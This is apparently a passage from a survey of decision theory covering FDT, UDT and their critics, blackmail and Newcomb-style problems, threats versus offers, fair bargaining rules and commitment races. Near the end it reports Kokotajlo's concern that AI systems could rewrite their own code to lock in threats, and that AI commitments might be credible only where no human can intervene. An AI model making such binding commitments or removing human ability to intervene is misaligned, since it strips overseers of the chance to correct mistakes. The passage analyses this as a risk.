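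Any theory can also do well or badly because of the circumstances. Schwarz imagines someone who offers followers of FDT only bad options and followers of CDT excellent ones. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in the problem at hand. This excludes Schwarz's case, as well as a tyrant who tortures everyone who accepts FDT. But a follower of CDT can say that it also excludes Newcomb's problem, because her winnings there depend on what is already in the opaque box. And if an outcome counts as depending on an act whenever the act is evidence for it, EDT will often do better than FDT.

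Demski admits that the paper should have defined fairness exactly, and proposes using the decision trees of game theory. A tree shows the agent's possible moves, the chance events, what she knows at each point and the final payoffs. It cannot show which theory led her to make a move, so the payoffs cannot depend on the theory itself. Within a tree, UDT selects the plan with the highest average payoff from the starting point. This makes the claim precise but also true almost by definition, and someone who thinks the agent should reason from the branch she has reached has no reason to judge plans by their average payoff from the starting point.

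MacAskill thinks it is wrong to score choices by an agent's earlier beliefs, even in ordinary cases. If an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus, this method seems to favour avocado. Demski correctly answers that a policy of eating whichever she turns out to like scores higher by those same earlier beliefs.

He also points out that in many problems, followers of CDT and EDT would choose to use FDT for future decisions if they could, whereas followers of FDT would keep their own theory. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that parents would be glad to hear that a daughter had adopted FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in. He would want her to avoid FDT if people burned its followers at the stake, and in practice he would want her to rely on rules of thumb, as he does, because nobody can do the calculations that any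 of these theories requires.

### Procreation

Schwarz's example "Procreation" is harder to dismiss as unfair, because nobody in it rewards or punishes anyone for holding a theory. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He also has reason to think that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

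Suppose he values a life without children at 10, a miserable life with them at 2, and never existing at 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended having no children, there would be a 90% chance that he had never been born. FDT then assigns an expected value of only 1 to remaining childless and 2 to having children, so he has children and is miserable. A follower of CDT in his position notes that he already exists, so he remains childless and gets 10.

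The example also weakens a common argument for FDT, that a designer who wanted an agent to do well would build one that follows it. Someone designing only the son could not affect the father, so she would have no reason to make the son follow FDT. Under FDT, the son considers what would have happened if the theory had recommended something different to everyone who faced this choice, including people his character could not influence.

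A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story is impossible if every ancestor followed FDT and chose exactly as his father had, because somebody must have been first. Schwarz answered that he meant only that father and son would probably choose alike. The commenter thought that FDT still does better in that case, because its followers are more likely to exist. Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better.

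They disagree about whether a possible person who is never born has fared badly. The question doesn't arise in blackmail, because the victim exists whether or not she gets a letter, so an average over both possibilities covers only things that might happen to her. Someone could therefore accept the advice to refuse and reject the advice to procreate. But they would need to explain why an agent should set aside the letter's arrival but not her own existence, when the updateless rule sets aside both.

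### Supposing that a function returns another answer

A follower of FDT supposes, for each possible answer in turn, that her decision procedure returns it. But a mathematical function can return only one answer for a given input, so all but one of these suppositions are impossible.

Mathematicians often suppose something impossible, such as a largest prime number, but only to refute it by deriving a contradiction. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction. So if a victim's procedure in fact returns "pay", supposing that it returns "refuse" implies both that she would get a letter and that she would not. Imagining the nearest world in which 6288 and 1048 do not add up to 7336 does not help MacAskill either. The laws of nature rely on arithmetic, so he thinks that world would have no atoms, and therefore no blackmailers.

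Schwarz identifies two further problems. An agent who makes such a supposition is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, so her degrees of belief no longer obey the rules of probability. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's hope of adapting a standard theorem about expected utility to FDT. It is also unclear what else she should hold fixed. If the function had returned something different for the blackmail letter, it might also have returned something different for other problems. She could then refuse because of the benefits of some other act in an unrelated decision.

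He asks why she can't suppose that she is the kind of person who refuses, since such people are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal in a passage that *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes. If she imagines only that she runs a different function, predictors of her actual function will make the same predictions as before. She must also imagine them predicting her actual function as if it behaved like the new one, which requires the impossible supposition again.

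Demski agrees that the problem is serious, and says it would seem damning if other theories could avoid it. A technique called logical induction partly addresses the worry about incoherence by assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, but so far it has produced something closer to EDT than to FDT. Demski thinks CDT will eventually face the same problem, because physics is mathematics, and supposing that an agent had acted differently means supposing that a mathematical fact had been different.

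Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog deny this. They say that when a follower of CDT imagines taking one box, she imagines a possible situation in which her way of deciding led her to take one box. This seems right about people, but it is less clearly right about a computer program that knows its own code and its input, because that code could not have returned anything else unless it malfunctioned.

An agent can avoid impossible suppositions by asking what she would expect if she learned that her procedure returns "refuse". Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. Suppose that a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and that the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks only at whether the agent has it. An agent who reasons this way may take one box because it would be good news about her genes, which is the kind of reasoning FDT was meant to avoid. The objection matters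 a great deal to defenders of FDT, but less to someone who only wants a reason to refuse blackmail, since updateless EDT refuses too.

### Which processes run the same function

Even if it makes sense to suppose a different answer, the agent has to know what else would change with it. FDT distinguishes a predictor who runs or represents her decision procedure from one who relies on a mere statistical regularity. MacAskill doubts that this difference is real. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different functions if it means "negative". He thinks there is no fact about which functions they compute beyond the physical devices and how we read them.

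Standard accounts of computation say that a physical process runs an algorithm if one can match its states to the algorithm's steps. Such matches are easy to find, so by this standard most processes run many algorithms at once. MacAskill worries that some part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's procedure. The agent would then have to consider how the economy would have differed if she had chosen differently, which is irrelevant to her choice.

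A reader of Bentham's Bulldog replies that the philosopher David Chalmers has a stricter account of when a physical system implements a computation, and that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. This seems a fair answer to the calculator example, but it doesn't help when two procedures are merely similar, as they are in most predictions. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing his algorithm would change his brother's, and the same question applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.7. He sees no way to measure the relevant similarity except by how often the two make the same decisions, and FDT cannot use that measure without treating mere correlation as enough.

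Many ordinary forecasts don't depend on the agent's decision procedure or anything like it. In one of MacAskill's examples, the predictor knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, although the wish to justify taking one box was a large part of the case for the theory. Similarly, a blackmailer might target people of a certain age and income because most of them pay. A follower of FDT who receives such a threat should pay, because the way she makes decisions didn't influence the forecast.

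Demski is willing to accept such verdicts, though he thinks a weak connection may remain between a person's choice and the forecast. If a tenth of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they heard as children, then supposing that one of them decides differently may mean supposing that the others do too. This would rarely change a forecast.

MacAskill finds it implausible that so much should depend on where one draws this line. He imagines taking a physical process that affects both the agent's choice and the contents of the box, and gradually making it more like a thinking predictor. At some point, a tiny change will switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one. Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has such switches, since a tiny change in value can make one option better than another. But when two options are nearly equal in value, an agent loses almost nothing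 by choosing the wrong one, whereas $1,000,000 may be at stake at MacAskill's switching point. A defender of FDT might do better to say that an agent can be uncertain whether a process counts as running her procedure and weigh the possibilities. Her expected utility would then change gradually, though this still assumes that there is a fact for her to be uncertain about.

### Refusal as a commitment

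MacAskill suspects that the two sides are evaluating different things. CDT and EDT are theories about which act to choose, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to be asking which way of deciding serves an agent best over her lifetime. If so, he finds it odd to present the two views as rivals, because paying can be the right act even if the right sort of person to be is one who would refuse.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, posted on 8 July 2026, develops this suggestion from the defenders' side. Nearly everyone agrees that if a person could bind herself in advance to refuse a good enough predictor, she should. The post proposes that she make one general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. When a blackmail letter comes, she refuses out of loyalty to her past self, and need not claim that refusing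 is rational or that she controls the past. The writer thinks people can do this by mental effort, as someone can get up early because she decided to the night before.

The post tests the idea on a version of Bomb in which the predictor has considered what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, which removes the ambiguity in MacAskill's original. In this version, taking the safe box sets off a glitter bomb and leaves the agent with several hours of cleaning. She weeps, curses the predictor for making a mistake and almost takes the safe box. Then she decides that there is honour in not betraying her past self, takes the box with the bomb and burns. Her choice is easier to understand as loyalty than as utility maximization, but that doesn't make it any more sensible. The story is close to Parfit's view that one can have good reason to make oneself act irrationally, except that Parfit would hope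 she could break the commitment when she saw the bomb.

One problem is that a follower of CDT would not extend the commitment to blackmailers who had already studied her, as in retro blackmail. The writer answers that nobody has been predicting humans accurately enough for this to matter. That is plausible, but it doesn't help a program whose original source code someone has already copied.

Another problem is that the victim may not be sure which decision theory is correct. A commenter on the post suggests that someone with this doubt should take the safe box, and the same reasoning can apply to blackmail. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, paying is worse than refusing by only $100 on average according to FDT, whereas refusing is worse by $999,000 according to CDT once the letter has arrived. If the victim weighs these losses by her confidence in each theory,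 she should refuse only if she is more than 99.99% confident in FDT. Whether theories can be weighed against each other in this way is controversial. And if weighing them leads her to pay, a good predictor will foresee this and send her a letter, so she loses the protection that refusing was meant to give her.

Dai objected in the comments that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too easily. He would rather find an account on which people should always do what is rational than one on which they must force their future selves to be irrational. The writer replied that rationality might have two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments. He treats the proposal as a starting point in the series it belongs to, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, where he argues that the full view requires claims about what exists and defends those claims.

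Bentham's Bulldog accepts that something like FDT might describe the dispositions one should want, but thinks decision theory is about which choices are rational, not about how to program an AI. He says that, as far as he knows, no academic decision theorist accepts FDT, and he thinks people should be sceptical of a view that nearly all the experts have considered and rejected. The experts' rejection is good evidence that FDT is a poor theory of which acts are rational, since that is the question they study. It is weaker evidence about which policy an agent should adopt, and many of them agree that the agent would do better as a refuser.

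The two sides would still disagree if they settled how to use the word "rational". When a victim who has made no commitment of any kind has just opened the letter, one side would advise her to pay and the other to refuse, provided the blackmailer predicts well enough by modelling how she decides.

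## Telling threats from offers and resisting unfair demands

Threats and offers can be hard to tell apart, which complicates the advice to "refuse threats and accept good offers." A mugger who says "your money or your life" is making a threat, but a drug company with the only cure for a fatal disease could say the same thing and be making an offer.

### The baseline problem

Robert Nozick began the modern debate about the difference between threats and offers with his article "Coercion", published in the same year as his paper on Newcomb's problem. On his account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another only if he credibly tells her that he will make the result of an action worse for her, and she refrains from it partly for that reason. A blackmailer whose victim refuses to pay therefore hasn't coerced her.

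Threats and offers both have the form "I will do this if and only if you do that". Nozick distinguished them by comparing their outcomes with the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which philosophers now call the baseline. A threat would leave someone who rejects it worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not.

*Coercive Offers* sets out a formal version by the philosopher Hillel Steiner. Let *a* be how good things are for the recipient if she complies, *b* how good they are if she doesn't, and *n* how good they would have been without the proposal. Then

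offer: a > b = n

threat: n > a > b

"throffer": a > n > b

A throffer combines a threat and an offer, as when someone offers a good price for a painting and adds that he will break the owner's windows if she won't sell. In mechanical blackmail, *n* is zero, *a* is −$1,000 and *b* is −$1,000,000, so the letter is a threat. *Coercive Offers* objects that an offer may not be worth accepting, in which case *b* is higher than *a*. Counting any proposal with *b* equal to *n* as an offer easily fixes this, but deciding what *n* should be is much harder.

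In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner regularly beats a slave. One day he proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer when compared with what usually happens, but a threat when compared with how anyone ought to treat another person.

Nozick also describes a drug supplier who normally charges an addict $20 and one day also demands that the addict perform a disagreeable task. This is a threat compared with the usual sale, but not compared with a moral baseline on which nobody should be selling him drugs. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* objects that Nozick lets the moral baseline decide the earlier case and the usual baseline decide this one. But Nozick's rule is to use whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes both proposals threats.

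Harry Frankfurt thought the normal course of events was too unstable to serve as a baseline. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) describes his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The merchant's customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a less attractive offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out whatever the person making the proposal contributes. The following table applies the three baselines to Nozick's two cases and to a stranger who asks for $1,000 to rescue a drowning child he would otherwise have left in the water.

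| Proposal | Compared with what would usually happen | Compared with what ought to happen | Compared with what would happen without the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave owner offers to skip a beating | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Drug supplier adds a task to the price | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| Stranger charges for a rescue | Offer | Threat | Offer |

The blackmail letter is a threat on all three baselines, so the choice between them doesn't affect the main example.

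Michael Gorr uses the recipient's preferences to decide whether any proposal is a threat or an offer. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people would prefer free electricity, so by this test a company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be threatening them. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) instead compares the proposal with what the recipient ought to have, which usually means what she has a right to.

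Wertheimer's test suits a court, which can say what people's rights are, but it is less useful between parties who disagree about those rights. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public. Even a contract can leave room for such disputes. In an example from *semi open thread blackmail*, someone agrees to build a car for £100, and the contract doesn't mention the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150, and the buyer much prefers black. Suppose the builder threatens to paint the car green unless he gets more money. He would not be breaking any term of the contract, but his only reason to use green paint would be to put pressure on the buyer. His demand is blackmail in the sense used for the letter, because he is threatening a harm he would not otherwise choose.

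### Whether policies make the distinction unnecessary

A follower of UDT seems able to avoid this problem, because she compares the results of policies without first classifying proposals as threats or offers. If accepting a proposal would leave her better off than *n* and rejecting it would leave her at *n*, accepting is the better policy. If she would end up below *n* either way, she refuses if a policy of refusing makes the threat sufficiently less likely, as with the blackmail letter. Some writers on LessWrong have concluded that calling something blackmail merely expresses a judgement, perhaps an unconscious one, that one should refuse it.

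This comparison assumes that *n* is the same whatever her policy is, which may be false in Nozick's slave case. Suppose that a beating is worth −10 to the slave and the task is worth −4. If the owner beats people out of cruelty and would do so whatever they were like, a slave who complies gets −4 and one who refuses gets −10. But if he beats people only to make them agree to extra work, and can tell who would never agree, a slave with a policy of refusing would not have been beaten at all, and so gets 0. The owner's words and past behaviour could be the same in both cases.

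A follower of UDT therefore has to know how the other side would have treated someone with a different policy. This is a factual question, whereas using the moral baseline requires agreement about what people owe each other. But the factual question can be very hard to answer, since it concerns things that never happened.

A LessWrong commenter suggested telling threats from offers by asking what the other person would do if he thought the agent could not respond to incentives. A stranger at the pond who asks for $1,000 to rescue the child is extorting money if he would in that case rescue the child for nothing, and selling a service if he would walk away. The commenter noticed that someone could get around this test by making himself enjoy hurting people, so that his threats would become offers to give up a pleasure. To close this loophole, the agent has to ask whether the other person would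 have changed himself this way if he had expected nobody to pay.

Some demands backed by a penalty will be made whatever policy the victim adopts. A driver who resolves never to pay parking fines will still get them, because the city has to deter everyone else and won't make an exception for her. She should pay, even though the fine is a threat on most baselines. A blackmailer would like to be in the city's position and may try to get there by committing himself before his victims do.

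### Refusing an unfair share

A demand can also exploit someone without clearly being a threat. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines two programs that can read each other's source code and play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each program gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Over four rounds, mutual cooperation gives each program 12 points and mutual defection gives each 8.

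The first program discovers that the second will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, as long as the first cooperates in all four. The first would then get 9 points and the second 14. If the first refuses, the second will defect throughout, and each will get 8. This bargain is an offer if the baseline is 8 and a threat if the baseline is 12. Yudkowsky thinks the first program should obviously refuse it, even though 9 is more than 8, because otherwise every program that reads its code will propose the same terms.

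He supposes that the agent has a standard for a fair outcome, here 12 points each. She should accept less than her fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. If bargaining fails, she should accept less than she would get without cooperation only if the other side also gets less than it would without cooperation. This second condition rules out paying a blackmailer, because paying would leave the victim worse off and the blackmailer better off.

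Refusing everything below 12 would be wasteful if the other program honestly believes that a fair split gives the first program 11 and itself 13. If the first program accepts that split, others will have a reason to claim the same belief. But the first program can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other. Both get more than 8, and the other program still gets less than the 12 it would have got from an equal split. Yudkowsky suggests that each side prepare a list of such compromises, in which every step down from its own idea of fairness also leaves the other side worse off. He adds that the agent must consider the other side's alternatives. Selling a buyer half as many goods at an unfairly low price does not penalise him if he can get the other half next door on the same terms.

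When there is no compromise to fall back on, the agent can get a similar effect by rejecting unfair offers at random, as a commenter on *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes. Suppose that two people can split $10 if they agree, and the agent thinks $5 each is fair. The other person proposes to keep $6 and give her $4. If she accepts with probability *p*, he gets 6*p* dollars on average, which is less than $5 whenever *p* is below 5/6. If she accepts 80% of the time, he averages $4.80 and she averages $3.20, so he would have done better by proposing an equal split. The limits for larger demands follow in the same way:

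| Proposer keeps | Accept with probability below | Responder's average at that limit | Average money lost at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

This rule is a policy in the same sense as refusing blackmail. Once someone has offered her $4, rejecting it only loses her $4, so the rule benefits her only if proposers can foresee it and adjust their demands.

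### The ROSE value

Yudkowsky's method needs a standard of fairness, and he deliberately leaves open where that standard comes from. Players' utilities have no common scale, so "half each" often has no clear meaning. *Cooperative Oracles* develops the method mathematically by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which she does not feel exploited, but someone still has to choose the set.

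Standard ways of choosing a fair outcome often start from what would happen if the parties failed to agree, which rewards people for making disagreement worse for others. One of them, the CoCo value, starts from a hypothetical fight in which each side maximises its own utility minus its opponent's, as *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains. The two sides then split equally whatever they gain by avoiding the fight. The ROSE value, proposed on LessWrong in 2022, was meant to avoid rewarding such threats.

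Suppose Bob owns a field next to Alice's hotel. If he plants crops, he earns $40 a day and she earns $10. If he leaves it as a meadow, he earns $30 and she earns $50, which is the highest combined total. Under the CoCo value, he leaves the meadow and she pays him $25, so he ends up with $55 and she ends up with $25. Now suppose he could also keep pigs there, which would earn him $35 and cost her $100. He would never choose this for its own sake, but the option makes the imagined fight much worse for her. He now ends up with $107.50, while she loses $27.50.

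Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob just enough to match what he could earn by ignoring her interests. He can earn $40 from crops, so she pays him $10 to leave the meadow, perhaps plus a cent to persuade him. They end up with $40 each, whether or not he could keep pigs.

ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". When both sides have choices, ROSE values are calculated as if chance decided who moves first. The first player chooses the most profitable move for herself, assuming that the second will respond selfishly unless she pays him to do something else. She pays him only enough to match what he would have got by responding selfishly. The second player can then propose the jointly best outcome, guarantee her what she would have got, and keep the rest. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what that player gets in the two orders. A weapon that does the same damage whatever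 the victim does is useless here, because it reduces the joint gain and the victim's selfish alternative by the same amount.

This gives Yudkowsky's method a possible standard of fairness that doesn't favour whoever can do the most harm. A player can still gain by threatening to spoil every response except the one she wants, but the ROSE value never gives her more than the best outcome she could have had in the original game without payments. The CoCo value has no such limit, and the more harm she can do, the more she gets. If the players cannot pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes, and they would have to bargain over which to use.

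Ignoring threats can also deprive honest sellers of their bargaining power. Suppose a baker has spent $1 on ingredients and can now only give a customer the bread or throw it away. If the choice is his alone in the model, he gains nothing by throwing the bread away, so under the ROSE value the customer owes him a cent. A baker who expected this would not bake. The customer could solve this by agreeing to pay $1.01 before he starts. If the model instead requires both of them to agree on a price, the ROSE value splits the gain from the sale equally. The price therefore depends on how the bargain is modeled, much as the difference between a threat and an offer depends on the baseline.

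### When both sides are honest

The losses in the table of $10 splits are the same whether the proposer is greedy or sincerely thinks he deserves more. If he believes his fair share is $6, he and an agent who insists on $5 will lose the deal at least one time in six. If he believes it is $8, they will lose it at least three times in eight. The agent can't make an exception for sincere people unless she can recognise them, because greedy people would claim to be sincere.

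In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful arrangement in which each side receives what the *other* thinks is its fair share. The two programs would then get 11 and 12 points instead of 10 and 11. In the $10 case, the agent would get $4, the proposer would get $5, and they would throw away $1. The proposer gains nothing by demanding $6, and the two sides lose less than under random rejection.

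Another commenter objected that under this rule the proposer loses nothing by being more unfair. He gets $5 whether he thinks the agent's fair share is $4 or nothing, so a proposer who even slightly enjoys hurting others will give her nothing. A small extra penalty for each step away from her idea of a fair split gives him a reason to stay closer to it. The commenter admitted that such penalties look like blackmail. The agent is destroying money she could have had in order to make someone else accept her idea of a fair split. If she thought her fair share was $9, the same rule would make her an extortionist, and a proposer who honestly believes his fair share is $6 may already think she is one.

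People who bargain repeatedly might reduce these losses by learning what others consider fair. But if an agent lowers her idea of a fair share whenever deals fail, others can teach her to accept less by refusing to deal. If she never changes it, she may keep losing deals with people who mean her no harm. This matters more in complicated negotiations, where there is much more to disagree about than how to split $10. A critic on LessWrong worries that the losses there could be almost as bad as if she never compromised.

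## Blackmailers who commit first, and threats aimed at acausal reasoners

A policy of refusing protects a victim only from blackmailers who take the policy into account. A blackmailer may try to ignore it, just as a city still fines a driver who has resolved never to pay parking fines.

### Two stable outcomes

Suppose the blackmailer chooses a policy too. He predicts perfectly and has the program from the mechanical blackmail case. He can start it only against people he predicts will pay, or against everyone.

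| | Victim's policy is to pay | Victim's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens only payers | She loses $1,000; he gains $1,000 | Neither gains or loses |
| Blackmailer threatens everyone | She loses $1,000; he gains $1,000 | Each loses $1,000,000 |

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. This table contains two. In the first, he threatens only payers and she refuses, so he leaves her alone, and either of them would lose money by switching. In the second, he threatens everyone and she pays, so the blackmail succeeds. Refusing would cost her another $999,000, and he would gain nothing by threatening only payers.

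Choosing by policy therefore doesn't guarantee the safe outcome. A UDT follower's initial beliefs have to include some view about which kind of blackmailer she will meet.

The safe outcome has one advantage. Whatever the target's policy, threatening everyone never earns the blackmailer more than threatening only payers, and it ruins him if she refuses. If his policy has no influence on hers, he should threaten only payers whenever he has any doubt that she will pay. But if she works out his policy before choosing her own, she will pay if he threatens everyone and refuse if he threatens only payers, so threatening everyone earns him $1,000.

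A victim who doesn't know which kind of blackmailer she faces can compare her average losses from refusing and paying. If a fraction *q* of blackmailers threaten everyone, always refusing loses $1,000,000 × *q* on average and always paying loses $1,000, so refusing is better only if *q* is below one in a thousand. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, work through a similar case using Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice faces a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor swerves if he expects her to dare no matter what he does, but a "crazy" one always dares. Alice loses 10 in a collision, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only he does. If she always dares, her expected loss is 10 times the probability that he is crazy, so she should give way to a daring predictor if she initially thought this probability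 was above 1/10.

A blackmailer can profit from such doubts without being crazy himself. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a mafia that extorts money from a different business each day. The owner offers a high or a low amount, and the mafia either accepts it or kills him. Owners fear that the mafia may be reckless, in which case it always kills anyone who makes a low offer. A mafia that only wants money would rather accept a low offer than get nothing that day, but accepting would reveal to every later owner that it isn't reckless. So until it has accepted a low offer, it too would kill anyone who made one, and the owners all pay the high amount. If the owners collectively forget the past, this mafia has no reputation to protect, so it accepts any offer and the owners offer the low amount.

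### Programs that read each other's code

Agents who understood each other perfectly might avoid the bad equilibrium. Computer scientists study this possibility with open-source games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004 and showed that programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example if each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

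Letting players read each other's code makes good outcomes possible but doesn't remove the bad ones. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes a proof that every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game, meaning one in which nobody randomises, is also a program equilibrium. The proof assumes that players may submit constant programs, which ignore the other program and always take the same action. If the blackmailer submits a program that always makes the threat, nothing the victim writes can change what it does, so her best response is to pay. "Always threaten" and "always pay when threatened" therefore form an equilibrium even though each program can read the other, and so do "never threaten" and "always refuse".

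Other results in this field, known as folk theorems, cover many more outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, summarise them as showing that suitable commitments can sustain any feasible result in which each player gets at least what that player could guarantee alone. In the blackmail case, the victim can guarantee that she loses no more than $1,000, and the blackmailer can guarantee that he loses nothing. Successful blackmail and no blackmail both meet these conditions, so we can't tell from the theorems which to expect.

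Using an opponent's code has also proved hard in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so fragile in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament that the most successful programs ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and colleagues on agents who can give up some payoff to simulate each other. Simulation can lead these agents to cooperate if distrust is all that prevents it, but it can also lower welfare by making new threats possible.

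The order of commitments matters in other games too. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) concerns a sender who has information and a receiver who acts on it. In one example, their payoffs add up to 6 in every equilibrium without commitments. If both can commit at the same time to giving up money after certain outcomes, they can get stuck with a lower total, because the receiver's commitment stays in force whatever the sender does and can make all the sender's alternatives unattractive. Letting the sender commit first restores the total she could have secured if she alone could commit. In another example, the outcome may be inefficient whoever commits first.

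### Commitment races

If the agent who commits first gets the better outcome, every agent has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this danger for consequentialists, by which he means agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options arose, even if someone created them by malicious behaviour. According to Kokotajlo, such agents are both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do it before seeing what the other did, they crash.

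"First" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order of events. An agent who predicts what another will do and adapts to it has in effect moved second, even if the other agent doesn't exist yet. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent who wants to move first has a reason to become updateless before she has learned much. She also has a reason to think longer before committing, since her commitments may be mistaken. Kokotajlo expects the pressure to be first to make agents commit much sooner than would be good for them collectively.

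In his main example, two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into a war.

These standards can give quite different results. Suppose that two systems can share a computer for 10 hours a day if they agree on how to divide the time. System A gets 1 point from each hour and can use all ten. System B gets 2 points from each hour but can use only five. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them 5 hours (5 points × 10 points = 50). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so A gets 6⅔ hours and B gets 3⅓, which earns each of them 6⅔ of a possible 10 points.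 If each has committed to the standard that favours it, they will demand 11⅔ hours in total, and each will think the other is bullying it.

One objection is that people seldom make serious threats or get into ruinous fights. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself by changing its code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. It might also be harder to retaliate against and need a good reputation less. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that an AI's commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene. People who want their commitments believed would then have a reason to hand decisions to AI systems and give up the chance to correct mistakes. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

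*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. The writer soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and the post now defends the scheme only as a way to stop a small overlap in demands, like the 1⅔ hours above, from turning into a disaster.

### Whether updateless agents avoid the race

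In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto argues that highly intelligent agents are unlikely to avoid these conflicts by being updateless, although some people expect them to. An updateless agent has to decide in advance which of its future acts will depend on what it learns. If it lets its behaviour depend on what others do, it can avoid conflicts, but others may exploit this by committing to be aggressive. If it doesn't, it may come into conflict with an agent that also refuses to back down. Which policy is better depends on the agent's initial beliefs about the others, so two updateless agents with different initial beliefs can adopt incompatible policies, each of which is best given the beliefs of the agent that adopts it.

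Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent should never be afraid of information, because it will respond to anything it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and admitted that he had caricatured such agents as scared of learning. He was concerned with whether they should *act* on information. This seems right, because a victim who knows that a blackmailer threatens everyone still needs a policy on whether that knowledge will lead her to pay him.

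They also disagree about how much greater intelligence would help. Soto distinguishes tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, from tasks that get harder as the agent improves, such as beating a copy of itself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing a copy, because agents who get better at finding agreements may also get better at finding ways to take a larger share. He accepts that the ability to find agreements might grow much faster, but sees no good argument that it will.

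Another commenter suggested that an agent should take account of whatever it calculates but remain updateless about what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it could think carefully before committing, and it could still refuse a blackmailer after seeing the letter. Soto replied that other agents may commit without first working out what this agent will do. They could exploit it, because it will calculate that they will never give way. The commenter was willing to accept some losses of this kind to avoid what he called the "mess" of being updateless about logic.

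### Reconsidering a commitment

Someone who commits early may have failed to think of an important possibility. Suppose Alice commits to always daring because it hasn't occurred to her that a predictor might be crazy. She thinks of this only after the predictor dares. A closed-minded agent would ignore the thought and dare. Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that she be "open-minded" and follow the policy that would have been best if she had thought of this possibility at the start. She asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, and swerves if it is above 1/10. She doesn't raise this probability after seeing the predictor dare, as she would in ordinary updating.

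Anyone who knows how an agent like this thinks can manipulate her. A normal predictor can dare just to make her think of crazy predictors, and she then loses 1 instead of nothing. The same trick works in blackmail. A victim who had resolved to refuse may realise, on getting a letter, that some blackmailers threaten everyone. If she decides she should have given this a probability above one in a thousand, she pays. A perfectly selective blackmailer who foresees this will send her the letter, though he would have left a closed-minded refuser alone.

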